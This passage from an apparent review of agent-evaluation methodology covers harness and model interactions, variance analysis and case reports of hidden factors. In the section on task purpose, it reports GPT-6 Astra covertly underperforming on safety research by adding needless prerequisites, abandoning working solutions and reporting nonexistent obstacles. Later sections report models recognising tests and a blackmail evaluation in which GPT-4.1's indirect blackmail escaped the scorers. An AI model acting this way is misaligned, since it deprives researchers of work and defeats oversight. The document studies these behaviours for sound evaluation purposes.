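A half fraction using only the 16 combinations with an odd number of components would have given a main effect of 0.158 for T, close to the 0.162 from the full experiment. But it would have given an interaction of 0.034 between P and M, compared with 0.009 in the full experiment. The difference is the three-way interaction between T, SR and R, which can't be separated from the P–M interaction in this half fraction.

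That three-way interaction is visible in the scores. Adding SR to T lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding R to T lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. Without T, the pattern reversed. SR raised the bare agent's score from 0.047 to 0.099 and R barely changed it, but adding both gave only 0.054. With 100 questions per combination, some of these differences are probably noise. An evaluator with only the half fraction couldn't tell whether the 0.034 came from the interaction between P and M, the interaction among T, SR and R, or noise.

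A regression with only main effects and pairwise interactions explains 94% of the variance in the 32 scores, but one component, T, accounts for 86% by itself. When used to predict combinations left out of the fit, the regression explained only 75% of the variance.

A fraction is therefore good for finding a dominant factor like T but poor for showing that factors don't interact, because its estimates depend on assuming that some interactions are absent. The smallest designs assume that no pairs of factors interact, yet those interactions are usually what an evaluator choosing controls needs to know about. Estimating all the pairwise interactions among 20 factors takes at least 211 setups (one for the average, 20 for the main effects and 190 for the pairs). This is far fewer than a million, but at 9 runs per setup it still requires about 1,900 benchmark runs per model.

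### The same models in four harnesses

Recent studies that cross models with harnesses have few enough combinations to run them all. The largest is *When Agents Fail*, which tests four models in four general-purpose harnesses on four benchmarks. It tests only three of the models on two further benchmarks, because the fourth can't process images. Those three models form a common panel of 72 configurations across the four harnesses and six benchmarks. Each of the panel's 12 model-harness pairs is scheduled to attempt 739 tasks four times, for a total of 35,472 attempts.

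The experiment used the same tasks, tool permissions, resource budgets and stopping conditions for every harness. Each harness kept its own prompts, tool formats, memory management and error-recovery rules.

The table compares two of the models on two benchmarks. SWE-bench-45 contains 45 software bugs that annotators expected to take an experienced developer at least an hour to fix. LOCA-Bench has 75 long planning tasks in which the agent must reach an exact target state. The figures are average percentages of tasks solved.

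| Harness | SWE-bench-45: DeepSeek V4 Flash | SWE-bench-45: MiniMax M3 | LOCA-Bench: DeepSeek V4 Flash | LOCA-Bench: MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 31.1 | 31.1 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| OpenCode | 32.2 | 62.8 | 31.0 | 21.0 |
| Pi CLI | 35.6 | 52.2 | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Codex CLI | 36.1 | 30.6 | 50.7 | 87.0 |

*When Agents Fail* gives the SWE-bench-45 result as an example of a reversal, because MiniMax leads with OpenCode and DeepSeek leads with Codex. The interaction is real. Moving from Codex to OpenCode raised MiniMax's score by 32 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 4, a contrast of 36. With 180 attempts per cell, differences between reruns would give that contrast a standard error of at most 7.5 points. The reversal is less certain. MiniMax is far ahead with OpenCode, but DeepSeek's 5.6-point lead with Codex has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the two models could be level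 with Codex.

The reversal is much clearer on LOCA-Bench. DeepSeek leads by 16 points with Pi, while MiniMax leads by 36 with Codex, and rerun noise would give each lead a standard error of at most 3.5 points. An evaluator who used only one of these harnesses would have found a clear winner, but the choice of harness would have determined which model won.

The paper's own measure of interaction is based on the valid completion rate, the share of runs that ended normally and left something the scorer could grade, whether right or wrong. Across the six benchmarks, MiniMax's average rate was 74.3%, OpenCode's was 88.5%, and the overall average was 79.0%. If the two effects were additive, MiniMax in OpenCode would have a rate of 74.3 + 88.5 − 79.0 = 83.8%. The actual rate was 91.7%, so the interaction residual is 7.9 points.

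Averaging over benchmarks can hide these residuals. Kimi K2.7 in Codex scored 17.6 points below the additive prediction on SWE-bench-45 and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench. Its residual over all six benchmarks was 0.1, so an evaluator who saw only the combined figure would think that Kimi and Codex didn't interact.

The study is also useful to an evaluator who can run only one harness. It measures how close each harness comes to a model's best observed result, counting only successes from valid completions and averaging over the benchmarks. OpenCode reached 87% to 89% of the best result for each of the three models. Codex reached 91% for Qwen3.6 but only 60% for Kimi. Using only Codex would therefore handicap Kimi, while using only OpenCode would affect the three models about equally on average. The evaluator would still need a crossed pilot experiment to discover this, and a new model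 might not follow the pattern.

### How much of the variation is interaction

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) crossed five open-weight models with five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. It ran each combination on each task with three random seeds, for a total of 8,025 attempts. It kept the model files, serving software, context window and one-hour time limit the same across harnesses, and left each harness close to its released form.

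They then divided the variance in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction and run-to-run variation. The last column below, which is not part of their results, gives an estimate of how much interaction would arise from run-to-run noise alone.

| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Between runs | Interaction expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 4% |
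| Finding facts in long records | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% | 4% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% | 13% |
| Using hospital websites | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 3% |

Averaging three runs doesn't remove all the noise, so some of the interaction share comes from noise. Five models and five harnesses give 4 × 4 = 16 independent interaction terms, and three runs in each of 25 cells give 25 × 2 = 50 independent deviations between runs. If the noise is similar in every cell, its expected contribution to the interaction share is 16/50, or 32%, of the between-run share.

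On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, noise could account for almost all of the apparent interaction. On the other three types of task, the interaction is more than twice what noise would produce. Wang and colleagues add the harness and interaction shares and get an average of about a quarter of the variance. Subtracting the expected noise lowers the interaction's average share from 12% to about 6%.

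The order of the models changed with the harness. On the website tasks, Gemma4-26B solved 11% with Codex while GPT-OSS-120B solved none. With Claude Code, Gemma solved 10% and GPT-OSS solved 26%. The gap between the two models therefore shifted by 27 points, with a standard error of roughly 8, estimated from the spread between seeds. However, Qwen3.6 came first with all five harnesses on both the website tasks and the long records, so someone who only wanted the best of the five models for those tasks could have used any harness to choose it.

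Variance shares also depend on which models and harnesses the experimenter picks. On the long records, the ratio of harness variance to model variance was 0.64 when Wang and colleagues included all five models and 1.45 when they included only three. Zhang and colleagues, who had proposed splitting agent scores into these components, found an equivalent ratio of 7.8 in their own experiment. They chose three models with similar leaderboard scores and three deliberately different harness configurations, which would tend to produce a high ratio.

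In that experiment, six of nine comparisons between two models reversed when the harness changed. But the scores came from only 100 tasks, and the models differed by only 2.5 to 5 points within a harness. If those tasks were as unpredictable as the full SWE-bench Verified, the score from a single run would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If the three models were equally good and their order under each harness was random, four or five comparisons would reverse on average, so six reversals are weak evidence of interaction unless each score averages many runs.

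For these reasons, if the harness accounts for a quarter of the variance on one benchmark, an evaluator can't assume that it does on another. Hardy and colleagues face the same difficulty when they estimate variance components from existing leaderboards.

### When a rerun moves the score as much as the factor

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran a smaller grid on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, crossing three models with the four scaffolds that τ-bench provides. Every cell used the same 15 tasks, a temperature of 0 and the same model playing the customer, with one trial per task. The figures are tasks solved out of 15.

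| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The largest change for any one model was GPT-4o's drop from 10 solved tasks to 6, or 0.267 on the benchmark's 0-to-1 scale. GPT-4o also tied with Sonnet under one scaffold and came last under another. When the researchers reran Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because it solved two tasks it had failed the first time.

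A difference of two tasks would undo most of the ranking changes in the table. The contrast between Sonnet and GPT-4o from Act to ReAct is also two tasks. None of the paper's tests comparing each model's extreme scaffolds was significant, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues present the grid only as a set of estimates. The grid's best evidence is for a main effect, since ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models. If the scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last for all three models about one time in 16.

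They found a much larger effect in their other crossed experiment, which uses their own benchmark. In it, an agent downloads trade records through an unreliable connection, cleans them and submits them. The original harness did nearly all of this work, and the original scorer checked the submission's format instead of its contents. They tested seven models with every combination of the old and new harness and scorer, using five seeds of one task.

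With the old harness, every model submitted identical data, so all seven tied under either scorer. An evaluator who kept that harness and changed only the scorer would have concluded that the scorer made no difference to the comparison. The new harness left the work to the models, and the scorer then mattered a great deal. The new scorer gave four models a perfect 1.0, GPT-4o 0.4 and two models 0, while the old scorer gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for data that was entirely wrong. One-factor experiments can miss this kind of interaction, though this example comes from a single task in a benchmark with known faults.

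Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested Grok-4.1 with every combination of two prompts (with and without an instruction to solve the problem step by step), extended reasoning on or off, and four temperatures. The model answered the same 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems once in each of the 16 configurations, for 624 responses. Because they tested only one model, their results can't show whether these settings change how models rank.

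Its main claim is that the best temperature depends on the prompt. These are the numbers of problems solved with reasoning on.

| Temperature | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 23 |

The biggest gaps between the prompts are 7.7 percentage points, or three problems each. The plain prompt leads by three problems at a temperature of 0.7 but trails by three at 1.0, so the contrast between the two temperatures is six problems. The study has no repeated runs, but its results allow a rough estimate of the noise. About 14 of the problems went unsolved in every configuration. If the model could solve the other 25 or so with some luck, the number solved would vary between reruns with a standard deviation of up to 1.7, and the contrast would have a standard deviation of up to 3.5. A contrast of six problems could therefore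 easily be due to chance, especially since it is the largest of several possible contrasts. The advice to use a plain prompt at moderate temperatures needs more evidence.

Salah and Muneer also report that extended reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6 at a temperature of 0 and by 14.3 at 1.0. Reasoning clearly helped, raising the number of correct answers out of 78 from 7 to 42 at 0, the lowest temperature, and from 3 to 43 at 1.0. The multiplier was larger at 1.0 mainly because the model answered fewer questions correctly without reasoning. In percentage points, the benefit rose only from 45 to 51. Whether two factors interact can depend on whether the evaluator compares ratios or differences, so it is best to choose the scale before seeing the results.

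The scoring method affected measured accuracy more than the temperature or the prompt did. Accuracy was 22% to 24% with automatic grading and 29% to 32% after a manual check of every response. An evaluator with this budget would have learned more from repeating a few configurations than from testing all 16 once.

### A harness is many factors

Even a crossed experiment with many repeats can fail to show which factors to control. When an evaluator replaces Codex with OpenCode, the prompts, tool formats, error recovery and stopping rules all change together. The experiment measures their combined effect and can't attribute it to any one of them. For instance, on τ-bench, the tool-calling scaffold ends an attempt if the model writes a malformed tool call, while ReAct lets the attempt continue. The scaffolds also prompt the model differently, so the scores don't show how much either difference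 matters.

Reading the logs doesn't always explain why a model's score changes between harnesses. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work, Kimi scored about 12 with Pi or Codex, 59 with DeepAgents and 70 with OpenCode. *When Agents Fail* reports that in 40.5% of Pi attempts, the model planned an action in its reasoning but then produced neither the action nor any visible text, which never happened with DeepAgents or OpenCode. This failure explains almost none of the gap, because the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness.

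Bundling is harmless for some target claims. If a company is choosing between two finished products, the result applies directly because the company will get the whole bundle. Bundling is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know which parts of a harness to standardise. Until someone separates the effects of those parts, the safe option is to fix and report the exact version of the whole harness.

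*HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, avoids some bundling by treating the model, harness, tools and provider as separate factors. It counts the harness's own instructions as part of the harness, but treats task-specific instructions as a separate factor. Provider is a factor because two companies offering the same model may add different system instructions or handle long contexts differently.

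Wang and colleagues built a simple harness with three parts that they could switch off: summaries of history, a running plan, and direct access to tools. Without direct access, the agent had to search for each tool and then call it indirectly. They tested two models on all 107 tasks with three seeds. These are the changes on the website tasks.

| Part removed | Qwen3.6 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
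| Summaries of old history | −39 points | −17 points |
| Running plan | 0 | −18 points |
| Direct access to tools | 0 | −15 points |

All four losses are distinguishable from zero, and the logs contain possible reasons for them. Without summaries, Qwen's history outgrew its input limit in 67 of 72 attempts. Without a plan, GPT-OSS's typical attempt shrank from about 176 turns to 63. An evaluator comparing these two models on such tasks would need to control the plan and the tool interface, because both affect the gap between the models.

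This experiment still removes one part at a time from the full harness, so it can't show whether the parts interact. Testing every combination of the three parts would have taken eight conditions instead of four, and twice as many attempts.

Isolating the effect of one part can also require unusual conditions. The commercial harnesses used summaries in only 2% to 5% of attempts, because the models' normal input limits were so large. Switching summaries off could therefore change the success rate by at most 5 points, so Wang and colleagues lowered the input limit until summaries were common. The 39-point loss shows that summaries matter when input space is short, but most users of those harnesses would rarely run short.

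A design that seems to vary each factor separately can still change two at once. In the Lean experiment, the cell with no tools is an earlier baseline in which the model answers once, while the other seven cells run the agent's usual loop of repeated steps. Comparing the cell with no tools to a cell with one tool therefore changes both the tool and the loop, unless an agent without tools would behave like a model that answers once. Similarly, two of the additions that Ho and colleagues tested use the same program to check files, so the estimated effect of one partly includes the effect of the other.

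*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* proposes that researchers agree on a shared reference harness and publish new features as separate extensions to it. Different teams could then cross the same features and combine their results. This would greatly reduce the work of separating the features' effects, although the results might not apply to a commercial harness whose other parts interact with those features.

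## Case reports: factors nobody had listed

Crossed experiments can only include factors that somebody has thought of. Evaluators discover others mostly by accident, when a score or an agent's behaviour looks wrong and somebody searches the logs for the reason.

### Answer options that never reached the model

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, set out to measure how harnesses affect scores on safety benchmarks. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan, then tested six models in four configurations. The analysis used 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected. The benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (siding with the user's opinions) and whether models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones.

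In the simplest configuration, the model answered each question directly. Two others added simple tools or a second call that criticised the first answer, and both scored within a point of the direct answers. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split each question into sub-questions, separate calls to the same model, known as workers, answered one each, and a final call combined their answers. Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly and 68.6% with map-reduce, a drop of 7.3 points.

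Map-reduce, which splits up questions, lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, but raised them by 8.4 points on the refusal benchmark, which isn't multiple-choice. These results don't show that splitting up questions makes models less safe in general.

Gringras traced the problem by recording the text each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Markers of answer options, such as "(A)", appeared in 75 of the 150 original questions, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 inputs to the second and 5 of 125 inputs to the third. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had never seen. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the study, describes the discovery as an accident and says it was not among the registered predictions.

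To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
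| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 safe answers that map-reduce had lost, or 60%. The missing options probably explain most, but not all, of the drop on these two benchmarks. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery could come from that instruction. GPT-5.2's 40% has a wide confidence interval, from 4% to 67%. Llama 4's loss seems to have a different cause.

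Gringras also checked whether longer reasoning could explain the lower scores under map-reduce. Asking models to reason step by step, with the options left in place, changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points on another set of 200 questions. Map-reduce lowered scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points, so longer reasoning alone is a poor explanation.

Losing the options doesn't always lower the score. On a set of two-option factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.8 points. This may be because a worker can often answer a yes-or-no question without seeing "yes" and "no" written out.

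Gringras gave every configuration the same questions, but that controlled only what went into the harness. An evaluator who wants to hold the question fixed has to check the text that reaches the model in every call.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions

Because of the missing options, Gringras measured how much answer format matters by itself. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Two of the five question sets tested knowledge rather than safety: the set of facts about AI and a set from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark.

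| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The scorer changed along with the format. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model graded the open-ended ones. Uniform leniency alone can't explain the results, because it would have raised all five open-ended scores, and the MMLU score fell. But the judge used different instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on some and strict on others.

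Some of the MMLU gap comes from questions that make little sense without their answer options. Gringras found three that referred to their options, and removing them reduced the gap from 8.8 points to 6.0 when models answered directly. An evaluator who converts a benchmark to open-ended form should look for such questions before concluding that the models know less than their multiple-choice scores suggested.

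The size of the BBQ gap is also less certain than the table suggests. The earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a gap of 16.2 points, with a multiple-choice score of 83.0%. The October version of the paper reports 94.3% for multiple choice and the same open-ended score. This 11-point revision is more than twice the remaining gap. Small choices in answer extraction can change scores by this much. Llama 4 often reasons at length before answering, and in one BBQ test its score rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when the software took the last answer in each response instead of the first.

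Answer format also changed which model scored higher. GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 15 points when the sycophancy questions were multiple-choice but lost by 15 when they were open-ended. The interaction contrast is 30 points, and with 70 questions its standard error is at most about 12, so the interaction is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

### Opposite effects that cancelled out

Map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. Compared with direct answers, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points for Opus, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%. With about 500 questions per model, each change has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for either. The average across models was almost the same, 33.8% with direct answers and 34.2% with map-reduce, so an evaluator who looked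 only at the average would have removed the harness from the list of factors to control.

Gringras looked for a reason in the sub-questions. Each sycophancy question describes the user, often including their politics or values. Opus repeated such details in its sub-questions for 50% of items, and Llama 4 did so for 26%. Across all five models, final answers sided with the user 75% of the time when the sub-questions mentioned these details and 60% when they didn't. This is a useful lead, but the models wrote the sub-questions themselves, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Deleting the details from the sub-questions and rerunning the final call would be a better test.

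Gringras found two more problems by reading raw responses from commercial agent frameworks. One framework appeared to beat another by 48 points on the factual questions. The scoring software had searched for a single capital letter, so when an answer began "I can determine that", it took the word "I" as the chosen option. Only one of the frameworks tended to produce long answers like that. Fixing the error reduced the gap to 15 points. The second problem was that the software had left the options out of the BBQ prompt, so no model ever chose "unknown", which had looked like severe bias.

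Gringras had also analysed the main results in hundreds of ways, varying choices such as which models to include. That check did not reveal the misread "I". Such checks usually start from the extracted answers, so they can't detect extraction errors.

### One maths test in three countries

Gringras's study began as a response to a discrepancy between government institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a joint exercise in late 2024, in which institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore all tested Llama-3.1 405B. One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples.

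| Institute | First score | Score after debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that the scores differed because of how the software extracted answers and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. A model that reaches the token limit halfway through a calculation never states its answer, and an extractor can miss an answer in an unexpected format. Either problem makes the model look worse at maths than it is. The institutes didn't report how much of Singapore's 6.3-point change came from each.

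The teams had documented their settings, including output length limits, so at least one of these factors was already on a list. Nobody knew it mattered until they looked at the responses. Singapore could have rerun its test many times and kept getting about 90%, because it was unintentionally holding the token limit and the extractor constant.

After the correction, the US and UK scores still differed by 1.6 points. If the margins the institutes reported are standard errors, this gap is about twice its standard error. The gap could be due to chance or to another small difference between the setups.

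The institutes' scores differed even more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, ranging from 73.3 to 82.7. The US team had deliberately spent more time improving its prompt and had asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the others gave basic instructions. This explained the gap without a search of the logs, but because several things differed at once, the exercise doesn't show which of them helped.

### Words in a file path

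Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud provider coding agents choose when the prompt doesn't name one. The test ran under the user name "azureuser", which appeared in every file path and error message the agent read. The agent chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Microsoft reports that its evaluators couldn't tell whether the user name caused the agent to choose Azure or whether it would have done so anyway. Finding out would require running the same task under a neutral name, and preferably also under one that suggests a competitor. If the name raised the share of runs that chose Azure from 40% to 60%, an evaluator would need about 95 runs under each name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This case is therefore evidence that the test was flawed, because its result couldn't show whether the name mattered, but it is only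 weak evidence that user names change what agents do.

Microsoft also reports that agents working in folders with names like "poc" (proof of concept) or "demo" skip authentication and simplify error handling. This is plausible, since people also put less work into prototypes, but the article gives no figures. The evidence is somewhat better for operating systems. When evaluators gave four models the same prompts on Windows and Linux, several chose Microsoft's .NET software on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. The operating system also changes the command language and the available tools, so this comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

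Another of the article's examples is the language server, a program that checks code as someone writes it. A developer's computer usually has one, but a stripped-down test machine may not. Without it, an agent may build for several steps on an error it could otherwise have corrected immediately. The agent could therefore do worse in the test than it does for its users.

Microsoft recommends running tests in a neutral folder such as "/workspace/project", which is sensible for comparing agents' default choices. But real users' folders have meaningful names, so an evaluator who wants to know how an agent performs for those users would do better to sample from the names they use.

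The article also recommends publishing a list of conditions with every result: the operating system, the versions of the tools, model and harness, and the configuration of the language server. The list omits the user name and the folder, so it would not have recorded the suspected factor in the azureuser case, even though it was written with that case in mind.

### What a task appears to be for

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was unusually unhelpful with safety research. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

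IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes the experiment that followed. OpenAI prepared two versions of the same code that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that a task looked like safety research in one version and research on making AI more capable in the other. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

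This is much stronger evidence than the azureuser case, because the technical content stayed the same. The gap also grew from almost nothing to 6 points during Astra's reinforcement learning (training by reward), which noise would be unlikely to produce. The effect of a task's apparent purpose therefore depends on the model. If an evaluator compared Astra with Sol using only the safety versions, Astra's score relative to Sol's would be about 6 points lower than with the capabilities versions. The evaluator might not think of the code comments as a factor.

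OpenAI tried to find the reason by leaving out some of the runs.

| Runs left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs whose reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also runs whose reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests, but doesn't prove, that ethical doubt was involved. The safety version made doubt more likely, so excluding the doubtful runs selects on something the experiment affected, as excluding crashed runs does. OpenAI's experiment with the instructions is more convincing. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, to about 9 points. This fits OpenAI's view that excessive caution is the simplest explanation, though the company hasn't established the cause.

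An instruction to be careful would have lowered Astra's scores on some tasks more than others. Such an instruction looks harmless, and many evaluators might include one.

### Cues that a model is being tested

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The news outlet Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests more often than it mentions them. According to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this limited how much its tests of Astra could show. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

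Evaluators can hold the cues constant by giving every model the same prompt, files and tools, but they can't hold recognition constant because it depends on the model. Suppose that recognising a test lowers any model's score by 5 points, and that model A recognises 80% of tests while model B recognises 20%. Recognition then lowers A's average score by 4 points and B's by 1, so A's lead is 3 points smaller than it would be if neither model recognised any tests.

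Discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested would make things worse. It would keep the runs in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it, and it would remove more runs from the model that writes down more of its reasoning.

A better option is to vary the cues by running each task once with obviously artificial names and files and once with material from a real project, then comparing the scores. If the difference is small for every model, awareness of these cues probably doesn't matter much for that comparison. This would still miss any cue that both versions share, such as the task being unusually self-contained. The reports on Astra show that newer models mention tests more often, but not how much this changes their scores on capability benchmarks, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the effect is large.

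### Can AI agents find these factors?

Searching for unlisted factors is laborious, which makes it a natural task to automate. Prism, a tool built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, does this by dividing the work among several AI agents. One forms hypotheses about which features of an evaluation affect the results, another finds the exact text to change, a third runs the different versions, and a fourth compares the transcripts.

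In one trial, Prism examined a test of misbehaviour rather than capability. A model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the test measures how often the model blackmails the executive. Prism compared prompts with and without a sentence encouraging the model to work independently. It also tried a neutral sentence of similar length, which helps to separate the effect of the encouragement from the effect of changing the prompt at all.

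The changes made GPT-4.1's blackmail more indirect. For example, it sometimes asked a trusted ally to apply the pressure. The test's scorers missed such cases because they looked only for threats sent directly to the executive. A lower score could therefore have meant that the model had changed its method rather than stopped blackmailing.

One of Prism's agents also noticed that if the software failed to find the sentence it was supposed to delete, it would continue without an error. The two prompts would then be identical, and the experiment would wrongly show that the sentence had no effect. Human evaluators can easily make the same mistake, and comparing the final prompts before a run prevents it.

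All three features Prism chose to investigate in this trial were passages in the prompt. It might not have proposed a user name or a token limit, and it is unclear how well it would do on an evaluation whose problems lie outside the text.

AI agents may also design experiments poorly without help. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) gave 13 models a simulated system with up to 18 variables and asked them to find the direct causes of an outcome. The agents had a limited budget for observing the system and running experiments. Over 3,802 episodes, 94.5% of the attributable errors came from failing to collect the right evidence, not from misreading it.

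Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when given experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed, and in 9 of 15 when the experiments let the other variables respond. When it designed its own experiments, it rarely held the other variables fixed. Multiplying its budget by 125 raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but mostly because it tested more variables.

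| Type of error | Share at the smallest budget | Share at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the variable | 90% | 0% |
| Tested it without holding the others fixed | 6% | 81% |

The figures for the largest budget are rough because they come from only 16 errors. Not every model had this problem. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found the right causes in every case in a set of 15. Three models that had never run such experiments started running them when the prompt included a five-step procedure, and they then succeeded in 40% to 87% of cases. That is encouraging for Prism, which also requires its agents to follow a procedure.

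An experiment that lets other variables respond can still be useful to an evaluator because it measures a factor's total effect, which is enough to show that a file path or token limit changes the score. Holding the other variables fixed matters for finding out why the score changes, as when Gringras had to separate the effect of the missing options from that of the rest of map-reduce. In a first search, failing to test a factor at all is a more serious error than letting other variables respond to it.

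The benchmark also leaves out two of the hardest parts of the evaluator's job. It gives the agents a complete list of the variables, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model could think of an unlisted one. Its simulated effects are additive, so an agent never has to find an interaction.

### How common these factors are

These cases prove that unlisted factors can change scores, but they don't show how often this happens. If such factors distorted 5% of 1,000 evaluations and evaluators discovered one in ten of the distortions, there would be five case reports. There would also be five if the factors distorted 50% of the evaluations and evaluators discovered one in a hundred of the distortions.

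Large effects are easier to notice. The misread "I" moved the gap between two frameworks by 33 points, and Singapore's correction made a difference of 6.3 points. A 2-point effect would often be within the noise, so nobody would look for its cause. The typical unlisted factor therefore probably has a smaller effect than the ones in these reports.

Evaluators usually need something to compare a result with before they discover an unlisted factor. Singapore's institute had two other scores for the same model, and OpenAI's researchers had another model that did the work quickly. An evaluator with one model and one setup might have accepted the same results. If a benchmark has no case reports, that may only mean that nobody has run it in a second way.

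A better estimate would need a second team to rebuild a random sample of published evaluations from their written descriptions and count how many scores changed by more than the noise floor. Of these cases, the GSM8K exercise is the closest to such a study, and one of its three scores needed correcting. Even if those three had been a random sample, the true rate could be from about 1% to 91%. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points would take roughly 100 rebuilt evaluations.

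## Statistical analyses of scores already collected

Leaderboards already hold results for many models in several harnesses, and analysts can study them cheaply because they don't have to run any agents. They can estimate how much each recorded factor contributes to the spread in scores, or compare released models to learn which training methods work. However, these analyses can only cover factors that the original evaluators happened to vary and record.

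### Separating signal from noise in a ranking

Much of this work uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists set out in a 1972 book on measuring human behaviour. In an essay exam, a marker who is strict with everyone lowers all the marks without changing the order of the students, but a marker who dislikes one student's style can change the order. Analysts use the theory to estimate a variance component for each such effect, then predict how reliable the ranking would be with more questions or markers. In an agent evaluation, the models correspond to the students, the tasks to the questions and the harnesses to the markers.

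Hardy and colleagues use this formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/*t* + V(model × harness)/*h* + V(residual)/(*t* × *h*)]

- V(model) is the variance between models after averaging over tasks and harnesses. It is the signal.
- V(model × task) is the interaction between model and task, or how much the models' relative strengths change from task to task.
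- V(model × harness) is the same for harnesses.
- V(residual) covers everything else that affects a single attempt, including luck.
- *t* and *h* are the numbers of tasks and harnesses that each model is tested on.

Task difficulty and the average quality of a harness don't appear, because shifts that all the models share cancel out of the ranking.

Each attempt either passes or fails, so Hardy and colleagues measure the variances on the scale of log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of success. On that scale, the luck in a single attempt has a fixed variance of π²/3, about 3.29.

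Suppose the variance is 1 for models, 1 for model by task, 0.5 for model by harness and 3.29 for the residual. With two harnesses and 50 tasks, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100) = 1/1.303 = 0.77

Most of the noise comes from the third term, which more tasks can't reduce.

| Harnesses | Tasks | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.77 |
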